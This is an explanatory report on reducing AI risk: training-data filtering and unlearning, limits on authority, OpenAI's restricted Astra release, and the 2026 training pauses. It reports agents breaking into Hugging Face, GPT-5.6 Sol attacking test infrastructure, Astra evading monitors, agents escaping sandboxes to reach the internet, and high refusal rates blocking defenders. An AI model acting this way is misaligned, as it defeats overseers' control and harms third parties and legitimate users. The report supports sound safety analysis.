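In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data keeps the model ignorant of the subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect keywords. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which meant about 8 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only 5 per cent of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

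O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general ability.

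The filtered models also withstood tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 more steps on 305 million word fragments of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

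But the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for such a passage could read it without the model, so the model may add little in these cases.

They also admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were small and weren't chatbots. The multiple-choice questions also test knowledge of facts, not the ability to make anything.

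Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, because a model can learn from short passages. An early model, for example, picked up some French from quotations in English text. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was still tiny by current standards. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, even though they knew less about the subject.

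Biology and medicine are fairly easy to separate from other subjects, but hacking is probably much harder, because repairing a security flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on one subject while doing normally on the rest. This costs far less than retraining from scratch, but recent tests consistently show that the knowledge tends to come back. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of further training raised accuracy on the forgotten biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points for a method called RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. Either gain would bring a model from 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options, to above 50 per cent. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had already wrecked their general behaviour.

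*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that further training on harmless data can bring back forgotten content, even when the data does not cover the forgotten subject. Ideally, this would not happen in a model retrained without that content. According to *KUDA* (2026), storing the model's parameters with fewer digits can also bring the content back, which suggests that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

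*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why models relearn what was removed. Existing unlearning methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker patterns last longer, and a method that targets them reduced relearning. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also slowed relearning, but didn't work as well as retraining the model without the unwanted data. Unlearning is therefore most useful where outsiders can't train the model further, as when a company runs it on its own servers and offers no customisation.

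A developer can keep its strongest model private and release a smaller or less able one. Rathi and Radford cite work in which researchers trained a new model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The new model learned the behavior the original displayed but not the capabilities it had hidden, and it matched a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that this experiment only covered models of up to 500 million parameters. The developer also still has to guard the stronger model.

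**Capping or pausing training.** A cap on training computation limits dangerous abilities that nobody thought to list, but it also limits useful ones. Token filtering is similar to a cap on a single subject. A pause may only postpone an ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back larger runs for longer. It used the time to improve isolation and monitoring and restarted its large run on 28 August 2026, so the pause did not put a lasting limit on capability.

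### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and took control outside it when the browser opened a web page.

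OpenAI left Astra's cyber capabilities in the model and restricted who could use them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code and writes repairs, but refuses to write programs that show how to exploit a flaw. A small group of testers got the more advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to give more people access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in what it restricts and for whom.

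These restrictions address only one of the two dangers OpenAI identifies: they make it harder for criminals to use Astra, but do nothing to stop the model itself from taking unauthorised actions, which could happen inside OpenAI before any customer has access. To reduce that second danger, OpenAI relied on training and monitoring. It tested models on very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Astra was also harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

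The restrictions hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected its checks to interrupt some honest work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already facing high refusal rates from advanced models before Astra's release. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch, some researchers say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This is a good reason to approve defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to give everyone the full functions, since attackers would get them too.

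In November 2026, OpenAI released a more capable and more reliable model while restricting who could use it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. OpenAI says it is better than Astra at most cyber tasks, although the outside testing company Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks. In a test with deliberately vulnerable services nearby, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber. Only selected customers can use it at first, and by default their automated requests must come from approved networks.

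### Making losses rarer or smaller

Suppose the refund agent handles a million requests over 100 days, and 1 in 10,000 goes wrong at an average cost of $1,000. The airline can expect 100 failures and a loss of $100,000. Suppose also that 99 of those failures cost $500 each and the other costs $50,500, perhaps because the agent refunds a whole tour group by mistake.

The airline could make the agent ten times more reliable. Or it could have the payment system release at most $100 per request and hold the rest until staff approve it. If staff catch every mistake in the part they review, the results are:

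| | Expected failures | Expected loss | Chance of a $50,500 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | $100,000 | 63% |
| Failure rate cut tenfold | 10 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Each loss capped at $100 | 100 | $10,000 | 0 |

The expected losses are the same, but only the cap limits how large a single loss can be. The cap also delays every legitimate refund above $100. If those make up 30 per cent of requests, staff have to review 3,000 a day, three times as many cases as the airline planned for. At $4 a case, the reviews cost $1.2 million over the period and prevent $90,000 of losses. A cap of $5,000 would delay far fewer customers and reduce the expected loss to $54,500. Adding the tenfold improvement in reliability would reduce it to $5,450.

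This cap limits the model's authority rather than its capability. Removing a capability also limits harm regardless of how often the model misbehaves, since a model that can't design a pathogen can't cause harm by designing one. Like the cap, it also limits useful work, because a model that knows no virology can't help a vaccine researcher.

A limit on payments is easier to check than a limit on a model's abilities. An engineer can read the $100 rule in the payment software and prove that it holds, but nobody can read a model's parameters and confirm that an ability is missing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks show only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, since a different attack might recover more of the missing ability. The dollar cap also applies to every payment, whatever the reason, while a filter covers only the subjects its designers chose.

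### Accidents, misuse and unintended aims

To reduce accidents, it is usually best to improve reliability first and to limit the system's authority so that the remaining failures stay small. Limiting capability helps less, because an agent that can pay correct refunds can also pay wrong ones. Capability limits make sense mainly for abilities the job doesn't need.

In misuse, the user wants the harmful result, so a more reliable model is more useful for causing harm. Limits on capability and access therefore matter most for preventing misuse. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can no longer control access, and the main remaining protection is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge. A company that runs the model itself can add refusals, classifiers and account checks, but these have to work reliably against people who keep trying to get around them.

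Greater reliability can make a model pursue an unintended aim more steadily, and data filtering may not remove the aim. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Limits on authority can contain the damage as long as the model can't get around them. The refund agent has no obvious way to rewrite the payment system's rules, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first got through the controls meant to isolate them. Permissions and isolation that contained an earlier model may not contain a later one that is better at hacking. The developer then has to strengthen and retest those controls before using the new model, or limit its capability until they are ready.

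## Whether reliability work can reduce risk without halting development

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether developers should stop building more capable models or keep building while engineers make them safer. Other dangerous industries kept developing while they improved safety, and some became very safe. Whether this approach can work for AI depends largely on how often failures cause irreversible harm.

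### The case for continuing

Many of the harms AI causes today are failures in ordinary use, such as a chatbot promising a discount that doesn't exist or a coding agent deleting a live database. Neither the developer nor the customer wants this, so a company that makes its agent more dependable can expect to sell more of it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that poor reliability is one reason agents have not yet had the rapid effects on employment that some people predicted. The incentive is weaker when outsiders bear the harm, as Hugging Face did when an evaluation it had no part in led OpenAI's agents to break into its systems.

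In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on that reliability research, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time to find and repair failures. They favour policies that help society withstand and recover from failures over policies that restrict who may develop AI. But slow adoption by customers does not slow a developer's use of its own models, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

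Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) puts the risk of death at 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold fall. According to the World Bank, airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4.4 billion in 2019, about 14 times as many. At those rates, roughly 890 passengers would have died in 1970 and 330 in 2019, so total deaths fell even as traffic grew. Safety does not improve every year, however. The airline association IATA counted 1.13 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2024, slightly more than the 1.09 it had reported for 2023.

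Aviation reduced risk partly by stopping individual types of aircraft. A new type needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and regulators can ground a type already in service. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and the American ban lasted 20 months while other aircraft kept flying. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies likewise require an agent to meet reliability thresholds before it goes into service. The precedent supports continuing AI development while keeping the power to stop a particular model, which is less than a general halt but more than voluntary improvement.

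### What specialists would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which technical research would do most to reduce severe harm from AI. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part. The respondents rated research areas they knew from a list of 105, on two scales from 1 to 5:

- **Importance** is agreement that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
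- **Tractability** is agreement that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a score of up to 25. These five areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
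| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The order is fragile. The top area would have come third if one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had given it a 4. The result for overseeing agents is more reliable because more people rated that area.

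In the survey, "reliability and security" covers much more than reliability as engineers define it, including alignment, interpretability and protection against theft. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involve testing for dangerous capabilities, which is different work from making a refund agent behave consistently. Such tests reduce risk only if somebody acts on a bad result, perhaps by delaying a release or stopping a training run.

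All but one respondent identified at least one area as both important and tractable. This is decent evidence that useful work is available, but the ratings do not compare that work with halting development. Some of the most important work also looked difficult. Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues think such areas probably need larger programmes over several years, and IAPS's summary of the *Expert Survey* recommends that the US Congress consider direct funding for the most promising research.

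### Would the gains come anyway?

Reliability research reduces risk only if it achieves something that ordinary progress would not. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that the two often rise together. A developer could therefore present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

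This can easily happen with reliability metrics. Suppose a new version of the refund agent raises accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent and outcome consistency from 0.36 to 0.64. An agent that fails at random would get exactly the same consistency scores at those accuracy levels. The whole gain in consistency therefore comes from the higher accuracy, though the airline might credit its work on consistency. The new version's failures are as unpredictable as the old one's.

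Rabanser and colleagues tried to design reliability metrics that would not automatically rise with accuracy, and they chose the metrics before running any experiments. The slow progress in reliability they found is therefore some evidence that greater capability does not automatically make systems more reliable, although part of the gap between reliability and accuracy comes from the scales used to measure them.

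A correlation also can't show whether safety would have improved anyway. Aircraft became both larger and safer over the same decades, but engineers had to work on each. The airline could compare two equally accurate versions of its agent, only one of which has had the consistency work. Any difference in their failures would then be hard to attribute to general progress.

The opposite danger is that safety research speeds up capabilities. One survey respondent feared that the survey's top-ranked research area could do this, because better forecasts of what larger models can do might help developers build them. Both worries apply mainly to research on the model itself. For example, programming a payment system to refuse second refunds doesn't make any model more capable, and developers wouldn't have got that rule just by building a more capable model.

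### More reliable agents do more work

A lower failure rate may still lead to more failures in total if people use the system more. Suppose the airline reduces failures from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000. Because of this improvement, it also has the agent handle rebookings, baggage claims and hotel vouchers, and the workload grows from 10,000 tasks a day to 200,000. Failures rise from 10 a day to 20, because the number of tasks has grown twentyfold while the failure rate has fallen only tenfold.

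Whether this is worse depends on who did the extra 190,000 tasks before. If staff did them and made a mistake in 1 of every 1,000, they made 190 mistakes a day. Together with the agent's original 10, that was 200 a day, so the total has fallen to 20. If nobody did the tasks before, the ten extra failures are new, and the airline has to weigh them against whatever customers gain.

People may also remove safeguards once they trust a system. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the agent's wrong refunds, so that only 1 request in 10,000 leads to a wrong payment. If the airline makes the agent ten times more reliable and then dismisses the reviewer, customers get as many wrong refunds as before. If it also raises the refund cap from $50 to $500, each mistake can cost up to ten times as much.

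The airline can guard against this by limiting total failures as well as the failure rate. With a limit of 10 failures a day, the agent could take on 200,000 tasks a day only if it failed no more than once in 20,000 tasks. Nobody sets such a limit for AI as a whole, so a developer could meet every customer's target while the total harm from its models grew.

### A dependable tool for criminals

Greater reliability also helps people who want to do harm. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, all of which must work. If an agent succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, the fraud succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time.

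More dependable agents could help defenders and criminals at the same time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks that scale is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed. If Anthropic's search found 99 per cent of the flaws, about 180 remain.

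### If the first severe failure is irreversible

Engineers make systems more reliable largely by learning from failures, which works only while people can recover from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this approach would fail with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task. They think that developers cannot control what aims such a system would acquire and that it could prevent people from correcting it, leaving humanity only one attempt. They therefore call for an international agreement to stop development before anyone builds such a system.

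Suppose engineers have to learn from 100 failures before a new kind of system is dependable, and each failure has an independent probability c of being irreversible. The chance of getting through all 100 is

(1 − c)^100

This is 99 per cent if c is 1 in 10,000, 90 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000, and 37 per cent if it is 1 in 100. For the refund agent, c is practically zero, so learning from mistakes works well. For a system that can attack infrastructure, c could be much higher, and a record of past failures cannot show that c is low if the worst kind of failure has never occurred.

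*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason to expect c to rise. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He worried in September that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation to support this judgment.

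Those who favour learning as they go can reply that milder failures usually come before severe ones. The Hugging Face incident was such a warning, and it led to repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that repairs tested on a system people can still overpower may not hold for the first one they can't. Neither side can settle this from the record so far. The case for continuing would be stronger if, over a series of incidents, repairs made for one generation of models also held for the next, much stronger one, but this would still not show whether repairs would hold for a system people could no longer stop.

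Halting AI development could delay cures for diseases. Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

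Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer would separate Amodei's reasons, because fear of losing to a rival is a reason not to stop alone, while the value of new medicines is a reason to continue even if everyone else would stop.

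### Slowing down to catch up

Amodei proposes a middle course he calls "pacing". Developers would keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide.

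He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that matter now. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. On this view, reliability work needs a slowdown to be done in time.

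*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day of the essay. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. A few days later, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He could point to Meta's delay as a sign that companies can hold back a model without a general slowdown. At the end of the month, President Trump also opposed a slowdown, according to *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026).

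### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in the second half of 2026, and in each case other work went on.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August, after the Hugging Face incident, covered only some of its reinforcement learning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it paused because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing and testing more capable models.

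The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new safeguards add about a fifth to the computation for the work they cover. On the same hardware, a 30-day run would take about 36 days. This small permanent slowdown may be easier to sustain than repeated pauses. The article adds that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that, about two weeks later, Anthropic revealed it too had temporarily paused some advanced training.

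In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

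OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

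OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These reliability tests led directly to a halt, but only for one model, much as regulators ground one type of aircraft.

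Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

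The article also gives METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. But the delay may hold back less progress than that, because smaller research projects continue and the January run can use their findings. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards. Three weeks earlier, it had announced two other new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

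OpenAI's September pause is the clearest case of reliability work depending on a halt. The company's engineers needed to find out whether the isolation worked before they put the most capable models back into it. They had to run some agents to do so, which shows how hard a complete stop would be for a company that tests its defences with AI. Other reliability work did not need a halt. METR and Redwood's review took place before the pause, and a company can add monitoring or payment limits while its products are running.

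None of these cases shows that the repairs were sufficient. The flaws that OpenAI's agents found were fixed in eleven days, but nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

### Who decides when to start again

In each case the company decided when to stop and what was good enough to continue. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. A developer that thinks it is falling behind has a reason to decide too soon that its repairs are complete.

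OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes common standards that would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If a model gives each correct next word fragment a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. Perplexity is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to particular dangers. A model with extra training in hacking could be much more dangerous than another with the same perplexity.

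In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei asks for laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. After training a much more capable model, a developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, and Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

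The values chosen would determine how far such a law differs from a halt. If the safety requirement is easy to meet, developers will carry on much as before. If nobody knows how to meet it, development stops at the threshold until somebody does. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, although they would not trust developers to recognise when the requirement had been met. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, thinks voluntary measures fall well short. He told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that keeping humans in charge of their civilisation would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".
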